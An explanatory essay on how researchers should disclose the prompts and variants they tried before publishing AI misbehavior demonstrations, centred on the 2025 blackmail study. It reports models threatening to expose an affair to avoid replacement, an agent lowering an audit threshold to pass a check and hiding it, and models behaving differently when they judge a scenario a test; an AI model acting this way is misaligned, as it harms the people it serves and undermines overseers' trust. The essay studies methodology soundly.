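# Disclosing the Search History Behind an AI Safety Result

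## What a search history is and why readers want it

AI safety researchers study, among other things, whether AI models will deceive, sabotage or threaten the people they work for. Much of their evidence comes from demonstrations, in which a team invents a situation, places a model in it, and publishes what the model did. The team has usually already tried many other situations, or other versions of the same one, in which the model did nothing of interest. A search history is a record of every scenario, variant and run that the researchers tried on the way to a published result, including those they dropped.

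Readers want the search history because the meaning of a demonstration depends on how hard it was to find. A model that threatens its user in the first situation researchers try raises a different concern from one that does so only in the three-hundredth, but the published transcripts can look the same.

### How researchers make a demonstration

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They think of a deployment in which a failure would plausibly do harm, simulate it, run models in the simulation and read the transcripts by hand. They then keep changing details of the simulation, rerunning it and reading the new transcripts. A transcript with compelling evidence of misbehavior becomes a case study.

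An invented example defines the terms. A researcher wonders whether an AI email assistant would threaten someone to avoid replacement. The *scenario* is the general situation: the assistant reads a company's mail and learns that a newer system will replace it on Friday. The *target model* is the model under test. A *variant* is one specific version of the scenario, with its own wording, tools and details, and a *run* is one complete execution of a variant on one model. A model's output can vary between runs, so the researcher runs each variant ten times. In the first variant, the assistant only learns of the replacement, and it makes no threat in any of the ten runs. The researcher then adds an email that exposes a manager's secret, and the assistant threatens to reveal it in one run out of ten. The researcher then also makes everyone who could stop the replacement unreachable, and the assistant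 makes a threat in eight runs out of ten. A *hit* is a run that contains a threat, according to the researcher's written definition.

The researcher publishes only the last version, with a rate of 80%. The search history would show one scenario, three variants, thirty runs and nine hits. Readers shouldn't take 9 out of 30 as the true rate either, since testing five more variants with no hits would have made it 9 out of 80. The fuller record is useful because it shows that the secret alone did very little, and that the model began to threaten people regularly only once the other ways out were removed.

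Real studies are messier. Lynch and colleagues use an *auditor model*, a second AI model that conducts the test conversation and plays the human characters, so two runs of the same variant can go differently. They count 20 runs per target model, and a third model classifies the finished transcripts. The number of hits then depends heavily on how a hit is defined. In one of their scenarios, a startup founder wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. Only creating or altering a lasting company record counts as a hit, so a misleading notice to investors does not. GPT-5.5 scored 13 hits in 20 runs under that definition, and a looser one would presumably have produced more.

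Another of their scenarios shows how much a published rate can differ from what the search found. In the case study transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant inside a fictional version of its developer, Anthropic. It came across what looked like a misreported safety result and coached a hesitant employee into raising it outside the company. But Opus 4.5 scored no hits in the 20 counted runs, where a hit required the model itself to send the material out. The researchers had also revised the scenario by then. Earlier variants, with a more active human go-between, had drawn more outside disclosure from the same model. The researchers mention those variants in one sentence, without rates. They do warn readers prominently that they aimed the search at interesting failures and that the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were iterating against. A low rate for another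 model may only mean that nobody looked for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

### The 2025 blackmail study

The question reached the public through an earlier experiment with the same lead author. In 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude 4. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the passage that drew attention. Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. A longer study in June covered 16 models from several companies, and the press led with its highest figure, as in Nolan's (2025) headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

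Aengus Lynch, a co-author, announced the study on social media in a post that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Lynch wrote that the team had been "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" and that he was shocked when the same prompts drew blackmail from every other frontier model too. He said that triggering the behavior "wasn't trivial". The team kept adding details to the scenarios: the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to persuade the chief technology officer, and the replacement had an imminent deadline. Each detail helped lead the model to see a harmful act as its only option. The prompts that the team had tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then worked unmodified on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, which come from four other developers.

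This unusually candid remark lets a reader see that the search was large, targeted a single behavior, and ran mostly against one model. The blackmail rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore partly reflects how well the tuning went. The results from other companies' models are better evidence because, by Lynch's account, nobody had adjusted the prompts to suit them. thezvi puts a lot of weight on this, arguing that it makes the result much less likely to be some weird edge case. That seems right for quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it does less to address the suspicion that the finished story points so heavily toward blackmail that any model that can follow a plot's conventions would continue it that way.

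Lynch's account still leaves out much of the search history. "Hundreds of prompts" could mean hundreds of scenarios or hundreds of rewordings of one scenario. (In a system card passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic later described a successor test suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios.) Lynch also didn't say how many times the team ran each prompt, how many times blackmail occurred across the search, what the team dropped, or how it decided to stop. If there were 300 prompts, perhaps 290 produced no blackmail, and only a rare combination of circumstances did. Or perhaps Claude resorted to blackmail in a fifth of the runs from the first day, and the team spent the remaining prompts making the behavior reliable enough to study. Lynch's sentence fits both possibilities, though "wasn't trivial" suggests the first. Someone deciding whether to give a model access to company email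 would want to know which happened.

Outsiders tried to work it out, and thezvi collects some of their attempts. Wyatt Walls reported a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Lynch replied that the behavior persisted without that line. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who had called the whole approach unserious, rewrote the scenario to be more realistic and to give the model less of an excuse to misbehave. Claude Opus 4 still very often misbehaved to preserve itself, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original report. This result is hard to reconcile with Lynch's account of how much work it took to produce the blackmail. One possible explanation is that the team did its tuning on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Opus 4 needed far less pushing. Hit counts for each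 model on the early variants would largely settle whether this is right.

Some of the details may have mattered for a reason other than pressure. When the team had Claude state whether it thought the situation was real or a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded "real" and 6.5% of those where it concluded "evaluation". Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model states it. A detail added late in the search could raise the blackmail rate by putting more pressure on the model or by making the story more convincing, and readers can't tell which without seeing the earlier variants.

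The same problem affects the current result. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But according to the passage Willison quotes from the Haiku 4.5 system card, Anthropic withheld full results from the successor suite because the model so often said it might be in a test, and because the variants were so similar that Anthropic suspected it was aware of this throughout, even when it didn't say so. The blackmail has stopped in these scenarios, but how far that result applies to other situations depends on how wide a range the scenarios cover.

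The study's purpose gives readers another reason to ask about the search. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results visceral enough to make an impression (quoted in Willison, 2026). Choosing a vivid example for that audience is fine, but a policymaker who hears "96%" will naturally take it as a statement about AI models in general, when it was measured in one carefully developed situation. David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has since used the number of prompts against the study, citing "over 200" iterations on Fox Business as grounds for calling it irresponsible.

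### The comparison with ape-language research

In July 2025, a few weeks after the blackmail study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the wider literature on "scheming", meaning a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

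Those attempts began well. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers and their colleagues wrote down the most impressive feats but did not count how often the animals produced meaningless sequences, or ask how often a striking combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, later documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He saw in the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the appropriate signs. Nim's longest "sentence" ran to 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published his negative results, and the funding collapsed.

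Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming repeats several of these mistakes. They object to missing control conditions, weak theory and language that credits models with beliefs and intentions. They also argue that researchers and journalists rely on selected anecdotes that look compelling in isolation, and this is the criticism that bears on search histories. Their main example is the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public either, so nobody can check what hints the model received.

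On the blackmail study their complaint is about construction. The study's supplementary materials, they write, admit that the story closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They accept that the result shows models can produce harmful, unethical behavior. In the vocabulary of the field it is an *existence proof*, a result that shows a behavior can occur without saying how often. They deny that it supports much of a *propensity claim*, a claim about how likely a model is to do something or what makes it more likely, because nobody knows whether the same thing would have happened in a less contrived situation. (Others reply that an existence proof was the whole point; *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* makes that case.)

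They say that specific examples can be very informative, and that authors should report how often they observed the behavior and clearly describe the circumstances. They also ask for rigorous statistical modeling, and say that preregistration, in which researchers register their plan before collecting data, may help.

The ape comparison is strongest on record-keeping. Terrace changed researchers' minds by keeping the dull stretches of tape along with the good ones. The comparison is weaker on replication, because no one could repeat Washoe's meeting with the swan, whereas anyone with a published prompt and access to the model can run it a thousand times. Summerfield and colleagues credit the AI field with high standards for releasing code and data. They also grant that the analogy breaks down because AI capabilities are growing fast and chimpanzees' were not. "Anecdote" is also a loose fit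 for the blackmail study, which did report rates. An author could meet the literal request for counts and circumstances by carefully describing the final variant and its hit rate. That would not fix the problem with Lynch's hundreds of prompts, which is that the rates for the other variants were never published.

Psychologists had a similar argument more than a decade earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) proposed that authors report their rule for ending data collection, every variable they collected, and every experimental condition, including failed manipulations. Authors who excluded observations also had to report the result with them included, and authors who adjusted for another variable had to report the result without the adjustment. A sixth rule set a minimum sample size. The three tested the rules on a deliberately absurd finding of their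 own, that listening to a Beatles song made students younger. The original write-up mentioned 20 participants and two songs, while the compliant version disclosed 34 participants, three songs and a series of unused questions. In *A 21 Word Solution* (2012), they condensed the scheme into one sentence for authors to paste into a paper. As quoted by Replication Index, a blog on research methods, the sentence affirms that the authors report how they determined their sample size, along with all exclusions, manipulations and measures. A dropped variant closely resembles a failed manipulation, which these rules would disclose. But the rules cover only what happened within a study that gets written up, and Simmons and colleagues conceded that the rules cannot reveal whole experiments that authors leave unreported. An AI researcher who regards each abandoned prompt as a separate pilot study could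 follow every rule and disclose none of the search.

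## What authors are now asked to report

To close this gap, a rule would have to cover the abandoned prompts themselves. Readers need to know how many variants the researchers tried, which ones they dropped and why, and how often the behavior appeared across the whole set. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have researchers report some of this. Most were designed for other problems, such as careless testing for dangerous capabilities or unreliable data analysis, so it isn't obvious what each would require an AI safety researcher to disclose.

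### Reporting failures alongside successes

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) makes the proposal aimed most directly at this field, a set of eight principles called the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Navaie argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it. Leaving out an inconvenient result misrepresents the risk.

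The principle that covers the search requires authors to report all results, including null and negative ones, to disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and to keep tamper-evident logs of the whole research process. Later changes to such a log leave a trace, for instance because each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. This would make it hard for a researcher to delete the failed variants and present the rest as the full search. The log would not reveal a variant that the researcher ran on another machine and never logged.

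To apply the code, a reviewer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, for absent, partial or met. On completeness of reporting, a paper gets 0 if it is visibly selective, with no negative results and no discussion of limitations. It gets 1 if it notes some limitations but shows no commitment to reporting everything. To get 2, the authors must report failures and null results alongside successes, give enough detail for others to challenge the results, and either fix their main outcomes in advance or explain afterwards why they chose the metrics they report. Reviewers may look only at the paper, its appendices and the materials it links to, and they give the lower score when in doubt. This default is sensible for search histories because authors who don't mention failed variants lose points. Authors who found their result on the first attempt should therefore say so.

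The scoring rubric requires less logging than the principle does. Full marks require a public place to report errors and a stated policy for correcting them. Tamper-evident records are required only for claims that someone will use to justify a deployment or governance decision, and then only for "core lifecycle events" and "where feasible". The scoring instructions don't specify whether abandoning a variant counts as such an event.

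To get full marks for reporting, the invented email-assistant study would have to include the two weaker variants along with the published one, which would give readers most of what they need. But if there had been sixty weaker variants, the author could write that earlier versions rarely produced threats, and argue that this reports the failures. The rubric doesn't mention the number of variants or the reason for dropping each one, though a strict reviewer might demand both as part of "enough detail". The author could also try calling the study exploratory, because Navaie scales the duties to the stakes and doesn't require full reporting of the most preliminary work.

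### How published papers score

Navaie registered a plan to have two people code at least 30 alignment papers, and reports a pilot on ten. One of the ten passed the test for complete reporting (10%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 40.4%), so complete reporting could be very rare or fairly common. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so it is not yet known whether another reader would agree. Only three of the ten concern safety evaluation or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), the work where search histories matter most. The other seven deal with training from human feedback, the inner workings of models, and robustness.

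Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations substantively, though Navaie concedes that this standard was easy to meet. Authors seem willing to say in general terms what might be wrong with their study, but much less willing to list what didn't work.

Navaie also tried the full rubric on eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Every one of them scored zero on the principle that includes full reporting. This looks damning, but the published score lumps together the reporting of failures, the disclosure of conflicts of interest and the handling of corrections. One of the two red-teaming papers got full marks on a separate principle that requires clear reporting of successes and failures, and still got zero here. Either the zero partly reflects something other than hidden failures, or the scoring was inconsistent. (The discussion also singles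 out the wrong principle. It describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, whereas the table of scores has it at 0.75 or higher in three groups out of four. Full reporting is at zero in all four.)

A second coder scored three of the eight papers, and the two coders agreed on 20 of the 24 scores (83%), with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect, and the weighted version counts a two-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point disagreement. By the usual conventions 0.79 is substantial, but three papers is a very small sample, and the figure pools all eight principles. No paper in the audit scored above zero on the principle that includes full reporting, so the audit can't show whether two reviewers would agree on which papers report their failures well. Navaie acknowledges most of this and describes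 the audit as an in-house check that people can use the rubric at all, on papers that were not a random sample. Later studies would need to test whether papers with higher scores hold up better.

### Describing how hard the researchers tried

Developers who test a model for dangerous knowledge also search through prompts. They call this *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best by rewording the questions, supplying tools or allowing several attempts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting such tests, limited for now to benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. They worry that a developer will try too little, get a low score and declare the model safe. A long search therefore reassures readers of a STREAM report, though it makes readers of a blackmail demonstration suspicious, and both want to see the same record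 of it.

At a minimum, STREAM requires a list of the elicitation methods, including how the evaluators prompted the model and which tools it had. For full credit, the report must describe how the evaluators designed the prompts, give examples where possible, and state limits such as the maximum time or length of a response. Developers should also report how much effort, such as time, they spent trying to get around the model's safeguards. None of the criteria requires reporting how many prompts the evaluators tried.

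McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample passages for developers to imitate, and these go further than the criteria. One mentions 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting past a model's refusals) developed over six weeks and 240 person-hours. Another describes six full-time researchers testing "a range of prompting techniques" for eight weeks. An AI safety author could write similar sentences about a search for blackmail. They would be a clear improvement on "hundreds of prompts", but would still leave out the results of the techniques that didn't work.

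STREAM's criteria on results come closer to covering dropped variants. Evaluators must give a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. They must also report what happened under major alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state explicitly that they ran no such tests. McCaslin and colleagues hope that making this a habit will discourage cherry-picking. A reworded email in a blackmail scenario probably wouldn't count as a major alternative condition, even though the invented example shows how much one email can matter. The explicit statement is still worth borrowing, because an author required to either report other variants or write "we tested no other variants" couldn't hide the dropped ones without writing something false.

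Developers were not giving this much detail before the standard appeared. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of elicitation. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers had not agreed to follow it. But Reed and colleagues had picked them as comparatively detailed examples, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

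Software engineering researchers face a similar problem, because many now build tools by prompting a language model and then report how well the tools work. For *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) read 286 papers from three leading conferences and analyzed 89 answers from the conferences' reviewers about what authors ought to report. About 52% of these reviewers thought it desirable for authors to report how they refined their prompts, and another 29% thought it essential. Around 45% of the papers did so, counting any mention of testing or tuning, even without details. Presumably far fewer papers give enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the search.

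Reviewers were less keen on requiring authors to test several prompt variations and report the results. Some 35% called this "exceptional", or beyond what they would normally expect. The paper is inconsistent about how the largest group, 43.82%, rated it, giving "essential" in the text and "desirable" in the final guideline. "Desirable" is more likely right, because the text also describes the practice as beneficial but not mandatory. About 43% of papers tested several variations and reported the results.

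Under the resulting guideline, authors *must* print the exact prompt and justify its wording, and they *should* report how they refined it and how other variations performed. This gives the finished prompt priority over the search that produced it, but for a demonstration of misbehavior the search should come first. In the email-assistant study, readers who saw only the final prompt would not learn about the two variants that hardly worked. Some reviewers saw the problem. One said that finding the right prompt takes "a sort of pre-experiment", and another wanted authors to document the whole development of a prompt as they would a program's.

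Korn and colleagues ran such a pre-experiment themselves, trying various prompts for sorting papers by relevance and keeping the one that missed the fewest relevant papers. Although their article is about prompt reporting, it gives only the chosen prompt and the names of the techniques they tried. It leaves out how many prompts they rejected and how much worse those performed.

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, ask for the most disclosure. They worry about researchers who use language models to analyze data and keep adjusting the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. The name comes from *p-hacking*, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Kosch and Feger want researchers to record the complete process of creating a prompt, including the steps, decisions and model used, and to report notable variations. They also cite the computer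 scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, who considers it a significant oversight not to report the number and history of unsuccessful prompts. This is the only request for a count in any of these proposals.

It comes in a short opinion paper, though, with no reporting form and no trial of whether authors could comply. The paper's main advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it", which doesn't help researchers who study the language model itself. Their situation also differs because an analyst who tunes a prompt until the model finds an effect in the data may have found an effect that doesn't exist, whereas a safety researcher who tunes a scenario until the model threatens someone has observed a real threat, and the doubt is about what can be concluded from it.

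### Committing to a test in advance

Another approach is to let researchers search as much as they like, then require a test they couldn't have searched on. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a version of this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Ordinary preregistration works because the data don't exist yet when the researcher commits to a plan. With a language model, the researcher can generate the data beforehand, as often as needed, and then "preregister" whatever worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the researcher settle the procedure on current models, publicly register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released.

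The registration has to contain the full prompts, the settings, the planned analysis and how unusable answers will be handled. The rules for choosing the model must be precise enough for a stranger to apply them to any new release. Otherwise the researcher could skip an inconvenient model and wait for a more favorable one.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues took two questions with known answers and looked for setups that produced wrong answers in a chosen direction. One task was to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common, so the right answer was zero. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should have fewer about half the time. They ran 11 setups on 20 models. Even innocent-looking choices changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them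 one at a time, but labeled 11% to 13% as AI-written when given ten at a time.

On the next model, 17 of the 23 false results from the reviews disappeared (73.9%), as did 32 of the 44 from the food diaries (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which 6 of the 7 setups that had misled the previous model failed on the next one. The median wait from an arbitrary starting date to the next release was about ten days.

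The food-diary figure deserves some caution because the threshold for successful p-hacking was low. A setup counted if the model chose the later day at least 53 times in 100, which random guessing would do about 31% of the time. Some of the 44 false results may therefore have been luck, and lucky results would tend to vanish on a new set of diaries whether or not the model changed. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, to detect small shifts, and report that the protocol also does well at most other thresholds. They acknowledge that two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each are a narrow base of evidence.

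This protocol would disclose almost nothing about the search. The researcher could try three prompts or three thousand before registering, and readers would see only the last one. Readers would, however, get a result that the search could not have been fitted to. They could still miss a search across registrations, in which someone privately registers many setups and publishes the one that works. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and point to safeguards in existing registries. One registry blocks near-duplicate submissions, and another makes registrations public after a delay.

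The protocol also fits AI safety research imperfectly. In the two test tasks, the model is a measuring instrument, so a true finding should hold when a different model is used. But safety researchers often want to know about one particular model. If Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail and its successor doesn't, the original result may have depended on prompt tuning, or the developer may have trained the behavior away. The protocol makes more sense for broader claims, such as that models from different developers will all resort to blackmail under the same pressure. Lynch's team did something similar when it tuned prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then ran them on other developers' models. If the team had registered the prompts before those models existed, readers could have checked that nobody had adjusted them, instead of relying on Lynch's account.

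### What is required and what is voluntary

None of these proposals is binding by itself. Navaie calls the eight principles "non-optional", but a trial adoption by a venue, funder or laboratory is the last stage of a plan that has yet to be carried out. McCaslin and colleagues offer STREAM as a resource that developers can follow and outsiders can use to grade them. The "must" in the software engineering guideline summarizes what reviewers said they expect. One of those reviewers might hold an author to it, but Korn and colleagues suspect that reviewers enforce such expectations unevenly. Thomas and colleagues write only that venues "could encourage" preregistration for the next model.

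Conferences make authors answer some questions about their methods. Papers at NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, come with a checklist that reviewers may use, although under the reviewer guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track, answering "no" to some questions is usually acceptable. The first question in NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* (2026) is whether the main claims accurately reflect the paper's scope, including how far the results can be expected to generalize. An author could not honestly answer "yes" after presenting the 80% from the email-assistant study as the rate at which AI assistants threaten people, but could after describing it as the rate for one specific variant, even without mentioning the other two. Rules differ between venues and change from year to year, so anyone preparing a disclosure should check the current ones for their conference, funder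 and employer.

Lynch and colleagues seem to have volunteered what they disclosed about their searches in the 2025 post and the 2026 follow-up. An author who wants to do better can combine the proposals, since each covers something that others omit. The table compares the proposed disclosures.

| Proposal | Number of variants tried | Variants dropped | Reasons for dropping them | How often the behavior appeared |
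|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navaie (ECAISA) | No count required | Yes, as failures and nulls | Not for variants, only for the choice of metrics | Null results required, but no rate across the whole search |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | No, though a sample passage counts techniques | Only major alternative conditions | Partly, in the account of prompt design needed for full credit | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs for the reported conditions |
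| Korn and colleagues (software engineering) | No count required | Recommended, for variations the authors tested | Partly: authors must justify the final prompt and should explain how they refined it | Recommended, for each variation tested |
| Kosch and Feger (prompt-hacking) | Yes, citing Morris | Yes, as part of the full history | Yes, as steps and decisions | Repeated runs to check stability, but no rate across the whole search |
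| Thomas and colleagues (next model) | No | No | No | One new measurement, on a later model |

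## How searching affects each kind of claim

How much of a search researchers need to disclose depends on what they claim. Sixty failed variants only slightly weaken the claim that a model can threaten someone, but they greatly weaken the claim that it usually does. In July 2025 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail study, replied to the critique by Summerfield and colleagues and distinguished three purposes that such experiments can serve. He was discussing control conditions (comparison runs without the suspected cause), but the same division helps with search histories.

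In red-teaming, researchers try to refute a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its developer's specification. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute it, so Hubinger thinks controls matter least here. He puts the blackmail study in this category. In capability research, they ask whether a model could carry out sophisticated misbehavior if it tried. One demonstration can be enough, provided the behavior is too elaborate to have happened by accident. In propensity research, they ask how likely a model is to misbehave in practice. Hubinger considers controls essential for this, because researchers can trivially make a model show almost any tendency by instructing it to.

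Propensity claims need to be split further into how often a model misbehaves and what makes it misbehave, because searching distorts the two kinds of estimate differently. Hubinger's scheme also has no category for studies that find no misbehavior, which are more convincing the harder the researchers searched.

### Showing that a behavior can occur

Summerfield and colleagues argue that even a worst case has to replicate, anticipating the defense that anecdotes are enough to establish one. A tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in may be cheating or may have misjudged one ball, and only the player's other calls can show which.

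A large search makes this worry more serious. Suppose a team runs 200 variants ten times each, and the AI model that classifies the transcripts wrongly flags one run in a thousand. Even if the target model never misbehaves, the team should expect two false hits in its 2,000 runs, and the chance of at least one is 86%. The most striking transcript from the search could be a classification error. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for sabotage. People reviewed a subset of the runs it flagged and found that all of them were false alarms.

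Reading the transcript and rerunning the same variant should catch most such errors. But rerunning can't distinguish misconduct from misunderstanding, because a model that misreads a task may misread it every time. In one test from *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a model compiling a review was supposed to flag an incorrect automated decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to flag it in 5,142 of 5,204 runs. A rerun would almost always reproduce this result, but the researchers warn that confusion about the task may explain some of the failures in this test.

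The two sides are partly talking about different claims. One genuine hit in a thousand runs is enough to refute "this model never makes threats", and a widely used model has far more than a thousand conversations. The tennis example, by contrast, is about whether the player is a cheat, which is a claim about a tendency. Researchers who claim only that a behavior can occur have to show that the hit is real, but can leave open how common it is.

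*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a public search for examples of this kind, run by the research group Palisade. Palisade offered prizes for cases of AI agents misbehaving, received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. In one winning case, an agent auditing a company's transactions failed an automated check because it had flagged too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000, passed the check, and did not mention the new threshold when questioned afterwards.

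The nine winning submissions out of 295 shouldn't be read as a misbehavior rate of 3%. The judges wanted novelty and "viral potential", so a genuine but familiar case could be passed over. Contributors could also keep refining a submission until it met the criteria, and only they know how many drafts failed. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge this refining and say they didn't try variations of the prompts themselves. They also print in red any wording in the winning prompts that might have nudged the agent, a practice other authors could easily copy.

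For an existence proof, authors should disclose at least the exact variant, the definition of a hit, the number of hits and runs when they repeated the variant, and the fact that they were looking for the behavior. The number of failed variants is useful but not essential, as long as the paper doesn't suggest that the behavior was easy to find. Anthropic's wording in its 2026 follow-up is about right. It calls its cases early warning signs and says they are not real-world incidents.

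Some defenders of contrived scenarios see a language model as simulating a character, so each scenario shows what the character does under one framing. On this view, an unlikely framing is worth knowing about even if it took hundreds of attempts to find. They also want researchers to measure how hard the behavior was to elicit, for example by timing how long people take to produce it, which would make the search history a finding in itself. Anthropic once did something similar when it offered a bounty to outsiders who could get weapons information out of its models.

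One team's history gives only a rough idea of the difficulty, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Another expert might have succeeded in five prompts, or given up after a thousand. To measure difficulty properly, several people would have to start from scratch without sharing notes, and the authors would report how many succeeded and how long they took.

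Failed variants can also show what a model does when it has a better option. In an interview for Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch explained that the team made the chief executive unreachable because the model had chosen to email the chief executive, and that even then the model could have accepted being replaced. By this account, the model sometimes tried a legitimate route when it had one. That is reassuring, and a reader can't learn it from the final hit rate.

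### Showing that a model is capable of something

Failed attempts do less to weaken a capability claim. A model that writes a working computer exploit on its fortieth attempt can write working exploits, though not reliably. The search becomes a problem when the model could have succeeded by a lucky guess.

Kaur gives a formula for how much a successful demonstration should count. If a procedure has a probability ε of producing a false positive, a success favors "capable" over "incapable" by a factor of 1/ε, assuming a capable model would certainly succeed. For example, a model that can only guess at a two-digit code has a 1% chance of getting it right, so success on a single attempt favors real ability by a factor of 100. If the researchers make 200 attempts and report any success, a guessing model has an 87% chance of producing one (1 − 0.99^200), and the factor falls to about 1.2. Readers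 who see only the successful transcript will assume the factor is 100. The researchers can restore that factor by testing the model once more with a new code and reporting the result whether or not it succeeds.

Few of the capabilities that worry safety researchers are this easy to fake. A model won't complete a long and coherent plan by accident, which is why Hubinger accepts single demonstrations, though he warns that researchers can easily overestimate how sophisticated a behavior is. It is often harder to decide whether a result is about capability at all. Hubinger's own example of capability research is *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming. The paper says that its scenarios measure both capability and propensity, and that the two are hard to disentangle. A model that doesn't scheme in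 such a scenario may be unable or disinclined to. When a long search produces a hit, the researchers may have found a task the model could manage or a way to persuade it to try.

The difference between capability and propensity affects how worried readers should be. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model capable of scheming is a risk even if it has no tendency to scheme, but consider it a lesser one, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Authors who can't separate the two should therefore disclose as much as they would for a propensity claim. When the claim is only about capability, readers need the number of attempts, any hints or tools the model received, and an estimate of how often a model without the capability would succeed by chance.

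### Estimating how often the behavior occurs

A search can inflate a hit rate through luck or by finding variants that really do produce more hits, and the remedies differ.

Luck is easiest to see when the variants don't differ at all. Suppose a researcher writes 200 variants, and the target model has a true 2% chance of misbehaving in any run of any of them. The researcher runs each variant ten times. For a single variant, the probabilities are:

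- no hits: 0.98^10 = 0.817
- exactly one hit: 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9 = 0.167
- two or more hits: 1 − 0.817 − 0.167 = 0.016

Any particular variant is therefore unlikely to get two or more hits. But the probability that all 200 variants get fewer than two is (1 − 0.0162)^200, or about 0.04, so the chance that at least one gets two or more is about 96%. On average, about three will. The researcher will almost certainly find a variant whose apparent rate is at least 20%, ten times the true rate, without having done anything dishonest.

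More runs per variant would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it. With 100 runs each, the best of the 200 variants would usually show six or seven hits, still at least three times the true rate.

Fresh re-measurement solves this problem. The researcher freezes the chosen variant, runs it again, and counts only the new runs. In this example, 100 new runs would produce about two hits. Including the old runs would give about four hits in 110 runs, or 3.6%, nearly double the true rate. The researcher also has to publish the new figure, whatever it is. Trying another variant because the new figure is disappointing only extends the search.

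Luck can't explain very high rates, however. In the invented email-assistant study, the final variant produced threats in eight runs out of ten. If every variant's true rate were 2%, the chance that any of 200 variants would produce threats in at least eight of ten runs would be about one in 4.5 billion. Rates this high, including the 96% in the blackmail study, reflect a real property of the chosen variant, and fresh runs will confirm them. It remains unclear how unusual that variant is.

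Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how much prompts can differ in their chance of producing harmful content. They had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they estimated an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response would contain the harmful content. Many requests that looked ineffective had a small chance of working each time, so they could succeed if repeated often enough. A few had a much larger chance.

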